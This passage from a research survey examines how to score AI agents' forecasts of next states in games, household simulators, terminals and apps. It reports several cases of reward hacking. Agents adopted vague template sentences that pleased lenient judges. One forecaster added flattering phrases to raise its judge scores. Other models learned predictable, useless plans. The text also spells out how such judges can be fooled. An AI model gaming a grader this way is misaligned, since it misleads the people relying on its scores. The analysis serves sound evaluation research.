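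The Sokoban instructions are lenient even about relations. To pass, a description needs to give only one relation between two objects, provided nothing it states is wrong. In one sample, the box is above and to the right of the player, and the target is above and to the left of the box. The agent's description puts the box above the player and the target to the left of the box. This omits half of each relation, but the verdict is YES. In the worked example, a copying agent that wrote "the target is to the right of the player" would probably pass, because that is true before and after the moves.

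Other instructions give credit for something other than a correct forecast:

- In Sokoban, the judge must answer YES at once if the box and the target are in the same position. Presumably this refers to the true state, in which case any forecast passes once the box is on the target. A small judge model could also apply the rule to the forecast itself, and would then accept the false forecast in the worked example.
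- In FrozenLake, the game about crossing ice, the judge accepts a forecast whose direction "aligns with needed movement". An agent can satisfy this by naming a sensible move, without describing the state that follows.
- In the 3D home, "will move left" can count as a forecast, while phrases such as "in front of" and "closer to" don't. Sample predictions in one of the agent's own prompts use both of those phrases, so the judge should reject predictions modeled on them.

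The first two rules, like the simulation score in *Dyna-Mind*, mix correctness with progress. This may be acceptable in a training reward, which is meant to produce better agents, but it makes the verdicts unsuitable for measuring how accurately an agent imagines states.

### Descriptions that satisfied the judge

The agents found some of these gaps. Early in training, they described levels in varied, often clumsy sentences, but they later settled on templates in which little changed except the direction. Wang and colleagues saw this shift with and without the reward for descriptions, so templates alone don't show that an agent was gaming the judge.

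The clearest case is in FrozenLake, where the goal is a gift. Late in training, the agent would write "The player will be at the position of the gift". Wang and colleagues give one example in which the player was at the gift and another in which the gift was still above and to the right. They call this reward hacking, meaning the agent learned to earn the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It was more pronounced with a training method that assigns credit to each turn separately, which made the agent better at finding whatever earned points.

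The sentence works because it is true whenever the plan succeeds. The fully trained agent reached the goal in 74% of FrozenLake test episodes, so an agent that always predicted success would have been right on the last turn of about three quarters of them. This suggests always predicting success as a second baseline. A forecaster should beat both this baseline, which does well when the agent is good at the task, and copying, which does well when little changes.

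The late Sokoban examples look similar. In two of them, the agent predicts that the player will move to one side and push the box that way to the target. Both predictions are wrong because the target is directly above the box.

Wang and colleagues responded by separating extraction from scoring. A language model turns the agent's sentences into a dictionary of objects and relations, and a program compares this with a dictionary of the true state using the F1 score. F1 combines precision (P), the share of stated facts that are correct, with recall (R), the share of true facts that the agent stated correctly:

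F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They also kept a list of the agent's most frequent sentences. The agent lost 0.1 points if a sentence was on that list and its F1 was below 0.7. Requiring both conditions makes sense because a frequent sentence may well be correct.

It is much harder to get a high F1 with a vague sentence, but an agent can raise its F1 by leaving out difficult facts. Suppose the dictionary for the worked example holds three positions, and the agent states all three but gets only two right. P, R and F1 are then all 2/3, which is below the threshold. If the agent had left out the box, which is the object it got wrong and also the one that matters most, P would be 1, R would still be 2/3 and F1 would be 0.8.

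A program that compares coordinates takes almost no compute. The language-model judge in *VAGEN*, by contrast, processed about 23 million tokens (word fragments) for the main Sokoban training run.

The models nevertheless played better after training with the judge's reward and the turn-by-turn credit method. Success in Sokoban rose from 0.61 to 0.79 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.63 to 0.92 for a 7-billion-parameter one, but only from 0.36 to 0.39 for InternVL3-2B, a smaller model from another family. These results don't show how much more accurate the descriptions became, because they are success rates and the reward and credit method were added together.

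### Coordinates or words

The evidence on how well agents play with coordinates conflicts, mainly because the experiments differ in who supplies them.

In *VAGEN*, the 3-billion-parameter model had to work them out from a picture. The table sets its Sokoban success rates, given earlier, beside those for two other tasks:

| Task | Plain language | Grid symbols | Structured coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
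| Sokoban | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| FrozenLake | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Robot arm | 0.91 | not tested | 0.94 |

Coordinates did worst in Sokoban but clearly beat symbols in FrozenLake. On the robot arm, they did about as well as plain language, and the 0.03 difference comes from just one of the four manipulation tasks. The robot-arm prompt includes a list of object positions, which the model only has to match to the objects in the image. Wang and colleagues think this is probably why structured descriptions worked there.

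*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* tested the effect of adding the exact positions of the player, box and target to Sokoban prompts that show the game as a text grid of symbols. Training with these coordinates raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 25.6% to 52.7%. Two other small models gained 3.5 and 10.4 points, while Qwen2.5-3B fell from 31.4% to 26.2%.

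A model given random coordinates in the same format stalled at a low success rate in training, so the improvement came from the positions themselves and not just from adding familiar-looking text. Familiarity may still play a part, since adding coordinates cut the Sokoban states' perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, from 163.9 to 19.6.

The two results are compatible because accurate coordinates in a text prompt save the model from counting symbols, whereas a model that must produce coordinates from an image can easily get them wrong and then plan from the wrong cell. The papers also differ in models and training methods, but the robot-arm result, which comes from *VAGEN* alone, supports this explanation.

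However, in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, adding coordinates to the text input barely changed the small models' results before they were trained on the game. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 16.3% of levels without coordinates and 15.7% with them. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, improved from 45.8% to 55.1% without training on the game.

*State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of benefit in open models of up to 70 billion parameters, also without training them. In Messenger, a text game about delivering a message while avoiding an enemy, replacing plain-language descriptions with coordinates left most scores about the same but lowered DeepSeek-R1-14B's from 0.58 to 0.44. Agents often failed to work out from the coordinates which way to go, and moved further from the goal. But keeping the plain-language description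 and adding only the agent's own position raised DeepSeek-R1-14B's score to 0.75.

Success rates vary a lot between laboratories, so the size of these differences should be read with some caution. *Beyond Prediction* retrained the *VAGEN* method on the same 3-billion-parameter model and got 0.41 in standard Sokoban, where Wang and colleagues had 0.61. The full version of the method got 0.52 instead of 0.79. The gap of 0.33 between plain language and coordinates is larger than both discrepancies, but the gap of 0.12 between plain language and symbols is smaller than either and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

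The format used for measurement should suit the agent's input. If an agent reads coordinates in its prompt, the experimenter can reasonably ask it to predict coordinates, and all five measures apply. An agent that works from images may have to describe states in words to perform normally. In that case, the experimenter can convert the true coordinates into spatial relations, score each relation the agent states with a program, and compute the copying baseline from the same relations.

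## Scoring failed actions, hidden contents and screens

Kitchens, websites and terminals have no grid coordinates, so forecasts about them have to be scored in other ways. Such a forecast usually contains several kinds of claim, and an agent may get some kinds right far more often than others.

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that turns on a sink with a cup in it, after which the cup fills with water. Suppose there is also a closed cupboard below the sink. Forecasts about this kitchen can then have four parts:

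| Part | Example | Could the agent have known it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | Turning on the sink works | Usually, from the rules, its location and what it is holding |
| Direct effect | The sink is now on | Yes, if it knows the rules |
| The environment's own changes | The cup fills with water | Yes, if it knows the rules and where the cup is |
| Newly revealed content | The opened cupboard contains a sponge | Only if it has looked inside before |

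Chen and Chen separated hidden contents from the rest of the observation in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. They took the true observation after each action and replaced every list of visible objects with "[contents not shown]", but kept arrivals, door positions, pick-ups and failures. An agent that knows the rules should be able to predict most of what remains. The separation is imperfect because the replacement also hides the contents of places the agent has already seen and could recall, and the edited observation still shows that a cabinet is closed, which the agent may not know on its first visit. An experimenter can fix this by checking the log to see whether the agent had already seen each fact.

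### Does the action take effect?

Chen and Chen count a forecast as predicting failure if it reports that nothing happens or that the agent can't perform the action. Executability agreement is then

(forecasts that agree with the environment on whether the action takes effect) / (all forecasts).

This figure can be high even if the agent can't tell which actions will fail. At each of their decision points, three of the four candidate actions work, so an agent that always predicted success would score 75%. It is therefore better to report errors on possible and impossible actions separately.

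Llama-3.1-8B described 86% of the impossible actions as carried out, Qwen3.8-27B 25% and Gemma-4-31B 27%. Broken down by the reason for the failure, the percentages are:

| Why the action fails | Cases | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes an object that isn't at hand | 658 | 77 | 18 | 6 |
| Moves an object the agent isn't holding | 417 | 95 | 31 | 32 |
| Goes to where the agent already is | 209 | 100 | 22 | 98 |
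| Opens or closes a receptacle elsewhere | 190 | 86 | 40 | 16 |
| Heats, cools or cleans without the object or appliance | 81 | 83 | 28 | 11 |
| Uses a lamp elsewhere | 22 | 73 | 14 | 0 |
| Other | 13 | 46 | 38 | 23 |

Qwen and Gemma have similar totals but different weaknesses. Nearly half of Gemma's errors involve a single rule, that the agent can't go to where it already is, and adding a sentence to the prompt might well fix them. Llama's errors look more like a tendency to describe what the action was supposed to achieve.

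Chen and Chen also tried a prompt that listed the main preconditions and had the model check them before forecasting. The share of impossible actions that the models described as carried out fell to 32% for Llama, 11% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma. But Llama also predicted failure for about a quarter of the actions that worked. Its executability agreement would be roughly 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.68, or 73%, slightly worse than always predicting success.

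These are fairly small open models, and Qwen ran without its reasoning mode. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several from September 2026, on 1,632 forecasts about code, business software, games, mathematics and dialogue. It distinguishes under-erroring, predicting success for an action that fails, from over-erroring, predicting an error for one that succeeds. Over-erroring was rare, at 1.2% of forecasts for successful actions. Forecasts were fully correct 53% of the time when the true result was an error and 16% when the action worked, but the difference mostly reflects how the researchers built the tests. Nearly all the error cases were short, and among cases built from the same template the gap was under 5 points.

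### What is in the drawer?

Chen and Chen score forecasts of newly revealed content with F1, the combination of precision and recall from the previous section. They compare the objects in the forecast with those the environment reveals, leaving out any object the action names. They treat each object as a specific instance, such as "mug 1". The measure applies only to actions that succeed and reveal something.

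As an invented example, an agent goes to a countertop and imagines mug 1, knife 1 and apple 1. The countertop really holds mug 1, knife 2, bread 1 and spoon 1. One of the three imagined objects is there, so precision is 1/3. The agent named one of the four real objects, so recall is 1/4, and

F1 = 2 × (1/3) × (1/4) / (1/3 + 1/4) = 2/7, or about 0.29.

The agent correctly predicted a knife but gave it the wrong number. Counting kinds of objects instead of instances gives two matches and doubles F1 to 0.57. An agent that has never seen the countertop can't know which knife is on it, so scoring by kind is a fairer test of its household knowledge. Scoring by instance suits places the agent has already visited, where it should remember the number. Under Chen and Chen's definition, a drawer that turns out to be empty gets no score, so imagining objects in it is not penalized and should be counted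 separately.

All three models had a content F1 of 0.16 to 0.18. This is weak evidence against them, since they couldn't have known much of the content. A better test is whether their guesses beat chance. In full episodes, Qwen sometimes imagined the object it needed in a place it hadn't visited. When it followed such a forecast, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits in its usual search without forecasts.

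Averaging the two parts would hide all this. It would also mix executability, which matters for decisions, with content, which mostly doesn't. When Chen and Chen swapped the notes a model reads about each action, its choices were better when the notes were right about whether the action could be executed, while the notes' content F1 made little or no difference.

### Changes the environment makes by itself

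Wang, Todd and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how well language models simulate text games. They modified 31 games about everyday science so that each one printed its complete state, and collected 76,369 transitions. They tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on 2,954 of these. GPT-4 received the true current state, so any error came from predicting the transition, not estimating the state. It then wrote either the complete next state or only what had changed.

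When the action led to a real change, GPT-4 got at most 59.9% of next states right. The games also record an intermediate state, after the direct effect of the action but before the environment responds, so the researchers could test each step separately. GPT-4 predicted up to 77.1% of direct effects correctly but at most 49.7% of the environment's own changes, even though it started from the true intermediate state. Most errors were in properties that require arithmetic or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. When GPT-4 had to predict both steps at once, it more often failed to update properties that it updated correctly when asked only about the environment's response.

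In a separate task, GPT-4 received the true next state and predicted the score, whether the game was over and whether the player had won. It was right 92.1% of the time when given rules written by a language model, 81.8% with rules written by a person and 61.5% with no rules. A single "simulation accuracy" that combined these results with the state predictions would be hard to interpret, because a model can recognize a winning state without being able to predict it.

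Models have improved a lot since 2024, but changes to things the action doesn't name are still hard to predict. In *GlobeBench*, average success was 43% when the action changed nothing, 27% when it changed only things it named, and 5% when it also changed things it didn't name. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 34% in the hardest group. These cases are also hard because nearly all of them are long audits whose answer depends on values that the model has to track over hundreds of turns, and one wrong value fails the whole forecast. In an audit that Saban and colleagues examined closely, the important number changes 49 times over 720 turns and never appears on screen. Grok 4.6 applied the right formulas to the wrong number. Its error was in state estimation, so the 5% is a poor measure of how well models understand side effects.

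### Changed and unchanged states

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict next states in these games and tested it on the same 2,954 transitions. The model learned first from DeepSeek-R1's answers and then by trial and error, with a reward for correct predictions. They report accuracy separately for transitions that change the state and those that don't. The last two rows of this table follow from their figures and those of Wang, Todd and colleagues, but don't appear in *RLVR-World*.

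| Forecaster | Unchanged (%) | Changed (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, after imitation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| Small model, simple reward | 73.6 | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| Small model, tailored reward | 83.7 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4, writing only differences | 73.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4, writing the full state | 63.5 | 59.9 | about 62 |
| Copying the current state | 100 | 0 | about 59 |

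The overall column is misleading because about 59% of the transitions leave the state unchanged, so simply copying the previous state beats the small model trained with the simple reward. The tailored reward raised overall accuracy by 30 points over imitation, but accuracy on changed states rose by less than 10 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model rivals GPT-4 overall but falls short of it on changed states.

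GPT-4 scored the 51.6% in its row on changed states when it wrote only the differences. It scored higher on them, at 59.9%, when it wrote the states out in full. Compared with GPT-4 writing full states, the small model is ahead overall but 26 points behind on changed states.

For web pages, Wu and colleagues score only the changes. A page's state is its accessibility tree, the structured list of headings, links, buttons and fields that browsers provide for screen readers. A matching algorithm pairs the items before and after the action to find which ones changed, and the score is the F1 between the predicted and the real changes. Copying the old page scores zero. The small model's F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.50 after imitation and to 0.65 after trial and error. A predicted change counts only if it matches exactly, so "Added to cart" would not count if the page read "Item added to cart". The researchers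 used only shorter examples to save memory, so these scores may not hold for long pages.

### Returned text and actual state

The output of a terminal command or software tool may reveal little about what happened. Copying a file in a Linux terminal normally prints nothing, so an agent can predict the output correctly and still be wrong about which file it has overwritten.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the current state of a simulated business system, a tool call and the tool's code, then separately scores its predictions of the returned text and of the changes to the stored data. When nothing should change, all seven models, tested without reasoning modes, got the stored data right at least 97% of the time. With one or two changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the returned text correctly 80% of the time but the stored data only 22% of the time. With seven or more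 changes, it got the data right 4% of the time. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since stored data can include clock times the model could not have known.

The opposite can happen too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the returned text of failed calls only 15% of the time because it wrote the bare error message without the structured wrapper. It always predicted correctly that the data would stay the same, but anyone looking only at the text score would have concluded that it couldn't recognize failures.

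### How *Qwen-AgentWorld* grades observations

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), has the most detailed scheme for grading whole observations. The team trained two world models and built a test from 2,170 real steps in seven kinds of environment: terminals, programming tools, other software tools, web search, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. Screens appear as text, mostly accessibility trees.

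GPT-5.2 serves as the judge. It sees the real observation next to the predicted one and gives each of these a score from 1 to 5:

- *Format*: whether the layout follows the environment's conventions.
- *Factuality*: whether the stated facts are correct.
- *Consistency*: whether the observation fits what happened earlier.
- *Realism*: whether it resembles the behavior of the real system.
- *Quality*: whether it is complete without being too long.

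The team averages the five and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100.

For terminals and tools, the judge's instructions distinguish details a model could infer from the session from those it couldn't. The predicted contents of a file written earlier in the session must match exactly. For times, process numbers, and files or programs that existed before the session, the prediction only has to be plausible and in the right format. This rule is sensible, but it means the score measures plausibility as well as accuracy. A model that invents a believable version number gets the same credit as one that gives the correct number, so it would help to report separately the share of details that match exactly.

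The team also wrote programs that check specific behaviors, such as whether an invalid command produces an error. The table gives both results, averaged over environments.

| Model | Judge's score | Program checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 58.7 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.6 | not reported |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 56.4 | 57.3 |
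| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.6 | 66.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53.4 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 47.7 | 48.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 46.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42.9 | 49.2 |

Qwen-AgentWorld-397B leads on the judge's score by less than half a point. It comes fourth on the program checks, although the paper's text puts it second. It may rank higher on the judge's score because 90% of its training reward came from a judge using the same five criteria. The training clearly did more than raise that score, since the model also scores 7 points higher on the program checks than Qwen3.5-397B, the model it started from.

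The averages don't show the large differences between environments. No model scored above 38 on web search, where the results depend on pages the model can't see, while the best scores for software tools and desktops were about 70.

The checks on errors cover only commands that really fail. A model that always predicted an error would do very well on them, so the checks also need a matching set of commands that succeed.

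The judge gives partial credit, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of forecasts are right. Qwen-AgentWorld-35B gets 56.4 here but passes only 14.5% of *GlobeBench*, where a single wrong value fails the forecast. The tasks differ too, but the contrast shows that a score is hard to interpret without knowing the grading rule. The top models on *GlobeBench*, the newer benchmark, were GPT-6 Astra with 49.6%, Grok 4.6 with 28.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 26.4%. Claude's safeguards blocked 41% of the tasks, which Saban and colleagues counted as failures. Claude passed 45% of the rest, but that figure isn't comparable with the other models' scores, which cover a different set of tasks.

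### Several acceptable screens

An agent that taps "Buy Now" on a phone can predict a checkout page with the right product, but not the delivery date or which advertisement will appear. A strict comparison with one recorded screen would penalize the agent for getting those details wrong.

Where the app can return to its earlier state, the experimenter can repeat the tap several times and score only what stays the same each time. Otherwise, before seeing any forecast, someone can list the facts that the action should determine. *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s instructions for judging screens contain useful lists of this kind. The one for websites includes the address, the page title, the text in each field, any open menu or error message, and the visible rows of a table. If the forecast gets the action's main effect wrong, the judge can give it at most 2 for factuality and quality, no matter how many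 background details match. The instructions also tie quality to whether an agent would choose the wrong next action after reading the forecast, but that concerns usefulness and would be better scored separately.

*MobileWorldBench* (2025) uses yes-or-no questions about the next screen as an alternative to judging free descriptions. The answers can be scored without a judge, and differences in wording and layout don't affect the score. The questions have to be about things that change, because a model can answer "Is the search bar visible?" from the current screen if the bar is always there. A paper should also report the share of questions whose answer is yes, which shows how well a model could score by always giving the same answer.

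Scoring can be too lenient about alternatives. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) uses a measure called action adherence, in which a judge sees the current screen, the action and the predicted screen, but not the real next screen. The judge can catch a prediction that stays on the same page after the user presses "Back", but not a prediction that a password works when the app rejects it. Action adherence therefore measures whether a prediction is plausible, and it needs to be paired with a comparison to the real screen.

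### Identical screens with different futures

Sometimes only one next screen is correct, but the current screen doesn't show which. For example, if an agent copied an address earlier, pasting will insert that address, but the screen might not show what is on the clipboard.

In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. The situations in each pair have the same current screen and next action, but different histories and different correct outcomes. The main score, PairCorrect, gives credit only if the model predicts both outcomes correctly. A model given only the screen and the action must predict the same outcome for both situations, so it always scores zero, although its ordinary accuracy could reach 50%.

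The researchers tested three world models with 8 billion parameters each. With the full history added to the input, the models got 5% to 16% of pairs right. With the true hidden state supplied instead, they got 70% to 89% right. Most of the errors therefore came from failing to work out the current state, and a minority from predicting the wrong consequence. The agent's own history contained the answer in these cases, unlike the case of an unopened drawer, so a scorer that treated every hidden fact as unknowable would miss these errors.

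### Judges and their biases

The Qwen Team compared three possible judges on the same forecasts. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest, but all three ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Rankings can therefore mostly be compared across judges, but scores can't. Even correlations this high don't establish the order of models whose scores are as close as those of the top two.

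A forecaster can also learn to raise its scores from the judge without making more accurate predictions. During training, the Qwen Team's model began doing this by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. The team responded by requiring exact matches for facts that the model could determine, hiding the model's reasoning from the judge and basing part of the reward on program checks.

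*GlobeBench* uses a model as a judge only when a program can't decide. The program passes forecasts that are equivalent to the real result and fails those that contradict it. GPT-5.6 Terra judges the rest, such as a game result worded differently, and records format errors separately from factual errors. On 130 borderline cases, Terra agreed with the researchers' provisional verdicts 79% of the time. In a test of only 59 cases, a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was no better than Terra at judging Sol's own answers, so there was no sign that Sol favored them.

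Judges can make mistakes even when they are shown the real result. Saban and colleagues had Terra rate 78 true next states that six people had also rated. Terra gave low consistency scores to nine states that all six people had rated as perfect. In five of these, it had recalculated a sum, a count or a code from the history and used its own answer instead of the environment's.

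## Separating a correct forecast from a successful plan

On the Sokoban level from *Dyna-Mind*, a true forecast can come with either a helpful or a useless plan, and so can a false one. The player starts at (2, 2), the box is at (3, 2), the target is at (4, 3), and the shortest solution takes four moves. The forecasts in this table are invented, except the one in the top row.

| Case | Plan | Forecast | True result | Moves still needed |
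|---|---|---|---|---|
| True forecast, helpful plan | down, left, down, right | Box on the target | Box on the target | 0 |
| False forecast, helpful plan | down, right | Box on the target | Box at (4, 2), one cell short | 3 |
| True forecast, useless plan | left, right | Player back at (2, 2), box unmoved | The same | 4 |
| False forecast, useless plan | right | Player at (2, 3) | A wall blocks the move | 4 |

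Real agents also succeed with false forecasts. In ALFWorld, Chen and Chen had Qwen3.8-27B imagine the result of each action before choosing one. It completed 90.3% of 134 household tasks, although the objects it predicted it would find in new places were usually missing. A wrong guess usually adds only a few steps, because the agent can look somewhere else.

How much a prediction error harms a plan depends on what the error is about. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this with a planner that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid world. The planner used imperfect world models, which were simple simulators and small networks rather than language models. Half of the 12 numbers describing the state concerned the player, key and door, and the other half concerned distractions such as a color and two wandering objects. Two of the world models had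 total prediction errors within 1% of each other, but the planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose errors were all in the distractions and 37% of the time with the model whose errors were mostly in the player, key and door. Across all 55 world models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error in the relevant half.

The planner was designed to ignore the distractions, so it isn't surprising that errors about them did no harm. A language model may well be distracted by them. Still, the experiment shows that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to success, which is a reason to report accuracy on the box's position separately in Sokoban.

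### What the *Dyna-Mind* score adds up

Yu and colleagues combine both questions in one simulation score. For each turn, a judge model gives up to 0.3 points for correctness and up to 0.7 for progress. The Sokoban points are:

| Part | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The player's coordinates are right | 0.10 |
| | Some of the boxes and targets mentioned are right | 0.05 |
| | All of the boxes and targets mentioned are right | 0.10 more |
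| | All of the walls and empty cells mentioned are right | 0.05 |
| Progress | The plan solves the level | 0.70 |
| | Major progress: boxes much closer to the targets | 0.50 |
| | Minor progress: boxes a bit closer | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| | No progress, or the level is no longer solvable | 0 |

The judge scores progress by comparing the true state after the plan with the state before it. The imagined state does not affect these points, so 70% of the available score measures the quality of the plan.

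If an agent picks the four moves that solve the level but gets every position in its forecast wrong, it scores 0.7. If its forecast is entirely correct, it scores 0.3 for planning "left, right", and also for pushing the box against the top wall, where the box is stuck for good.

A predictor that just copies the current state and predicts nothing also scores well if the plan is good. For the solving plan, it would get the player and the box wrong but the target right, which earns 0.05. It would earn another 0.05 for describing the walls and empty cells correctly. With 0.7 for progress, the total is 0.8.

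The judge checks only the boxes and targets that the agent mentions, so an agent can leave out the box and still get a full correctness score.

In ALFWorld, the progress points are similar, and finding an object that the task requires counts as major progress. The correctness points work differently:

- A forecast that is nearly identical to the true observation earns 0.3.
- Correctly predicting that a needed object will be there earns 0.2.
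- Visiting a relevant place and describing it roughly right earns 0.1 to 0.2.
- Imagining a needed object that isn't there earns 0.
- If nothing happened, correctness is 0 whatever the agent predicted.

Under the last rule, an agent that correctly predicts "Nothing happens." gets the same 0 as one that imagines picking up a mug it can't reach. This probably matters little for chosen branches, since agents seldom choose a plan they expect to fail. It would matter much more if somebody used these rules to grade forecasts for every candidate action. Qwen3.8-27B recognized 75% of the impossible actions in Chen and Chen's experiment, and it would get no credit for recognizing them.

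The rule about missing objects penalizes unlucky guesses as well as bad forecasts, since an agent can make a reasonable guess about what is in an unopened drawer and still be wrong.

### What the published totals allow

Yu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report only the total scores. The table lists these scores alongside the success rates (in percent) and the correlation r between score and success. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

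| Agent | Sokoban success | Score | r | ALFWorld success | Score | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 35.4 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 55.2 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.6 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 62.5 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| ReSim | 96.4 | 1.00 | none | 87.7 | 1.00 | none |
| Qwen, *Dyna-Think* training | 74.0 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 63.2 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
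| Qwen, imitating R1 | 72.5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 59.4 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, imitating ReSim | 71.9 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 78.9 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| The same, then GRPO | 79.1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 87.0 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| The same, then Dyna-GRPO | 82.5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 92.5 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

ReSim searches the real environment before each move and has a language model write up the search as reasoning. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. In Dyna-GRPO, Yu and colleagues' version, the model also revises its replies during training after seeing the real results of its plans.

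The rest of the analysis of these scores is an inference from the published rules and totals, and Yu and colleagues don't make it themselves. Progress is worth at most 0.7, so

total − 0.7 ≤ mean correctness ≤ 0.3,

and correctness also can't be negative or exceed the total. DeepSeek-R1's 0.93 on Sokoban therefore implies an average correctness of at least 0.23 out of 0.3. This supports Yu and colleagues' view that R1 can simulate Sokoban well.

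They also conclude that R1 struggles to model the layout in ALFWorld, where its total score was 0.36. They may be right, but that total is consistent with any correctness score from 0 to 0.3, which is the full scale. The same is true of the Dyna-GRPO model's 0.43. Of the 16 totals for agents other than ReSim, only three narrow the range of possible correctness scores. One is R1's total on Sokoban. The other two are the untrained Qwen model's, which mean its correctness can't exceed 0.21 on Sokoban or 0.18 in ALFWorld.

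An agent can complete 92.5% of its tasks and score only 0.43, probably because the score is an average over turns and an agent in ALFWorld spends many turns searching. In a hypothetical successful episode of ten turns, eight search turns might receive 0.1 each for progress, the turn that finds the object 0.5, and the turn that finishes the task 0.7. Average progress would be 0.2, so even an agent with flawless forecasts would score only 0.5. A score of 0.43 could therefore come from an agent that forecasts very well, or from one that forecasts badly but finds objects faster.

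Small differences between the scores are also hard to interpret. The Dyna-GRPO model scores 0.05 higher than the GRPO model in both environments, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that their method improves simulation as well as task performance. But the score would also rise by 0.05 if one plan in 14 went from making no progress to solving the task, with no change in forecasting. The Dyna-GRPO model also succeeds more often, so better plans could explain the whole difference.

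ReSim's 1.00 is on a different scale from the other scores. Yu and colleagues describe its simulation as perfect "by construction" because its reasoning summarizes states that the search reached. This argument covers only whether the simulation is correct. To average 1.00 under the judge's rules, ReSim would also need nearly every plan to finish the task, but it searched only two moves ahead in ALFWorld and failed 12% of the tasks. In the ALFWorld situations that Chen and Chen collected, the median shortest solution was three moves long, so in at least half of them no two-move plan could have finished the task. A fair comparison would run ReSim's replies through the same judge, which would also catch any mistakes that DeepSeek-V3 made when it wrote up the searches.

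### Why the score rises with success

Part of each correlation in the table is built into the score, so the correlations are weaker evidence that good imagining leads to success than they appear. Suppose an agent's forecasts score 0.2 for correctness in every episode, whether it succeeds or fails, and its plans score 0.7 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. Its total scores are then 0.9 and 0.2, which correlate perfectly with success even though its forecasts were equally accurate in both kinds of episode.

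Actual episodes are less clear-cut, since a failing agent can make some progress and a successful one can waste turns. Still, a successful episode normally ends with a plan that solves the task, and that plan earns 0.7 for its turn. The published figures don't show how much of the correlation would remain without these points.

*Dyna-Think* measures forecast accuracy without a progress term. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each forecast was correct, given the state that followed, on computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. For the five models they tested, the correlation between a model's forecast accuracy on a task and its success was between 0.32 and 0.45. DeepSeek-R1, which appears in both papers, had a correlation of 0.37 on OSWorld, 0.70 on ALFWorld and 0.96 on Sokoban.

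One can't attribute this whole difference to the progress points, because the tasks and the judge were also different, the forecasts covered a single action, and the papers used different correlation formulas (Pearson's in *Dyna-Think* and Spearman's, which compares ranks, in *Dyna-Mind*). But the lower figures are better evidence about forecasting, because success isn't counted directly in the accuracy score, and they suggest a modest link between accuracy and success. The best model Yu and colleagues trained, for example, forecast correctly slightly more often than R1 (55.7% against 53.1%) but completed fewer tasks (26.6% against 31.2%).

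### Why a trainer may want both

Rewarding an agent only for correct predictions can encourage plans whose results are easy to predict, even if they don't solve the task. In Sokoban, an agent could walk left and right forever and predict every state perfectly.

Wang (2026) found a similar failure in ALFWorld. The paper's title, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't just sit in a dark room. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 10 points for completing a task and small additional rewards for predicting the next observation more accurately than the one before. The prediction rewards could change an episode's total by at most 0.1 points. In every ALFWorld run that kept them throughout training with standard GRPO, the model ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks.

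Such a small reward could do this because of how GRPO compares attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group fails, the attempts may differ only in their prediction rewards. Let sᵢ be the prediction score of attempt i, s̄ the group's average, σ the standard deviation of these scores and λ the weight on them. Leaving aside penalties for invalid actions, the signal for attempt i is

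λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ.

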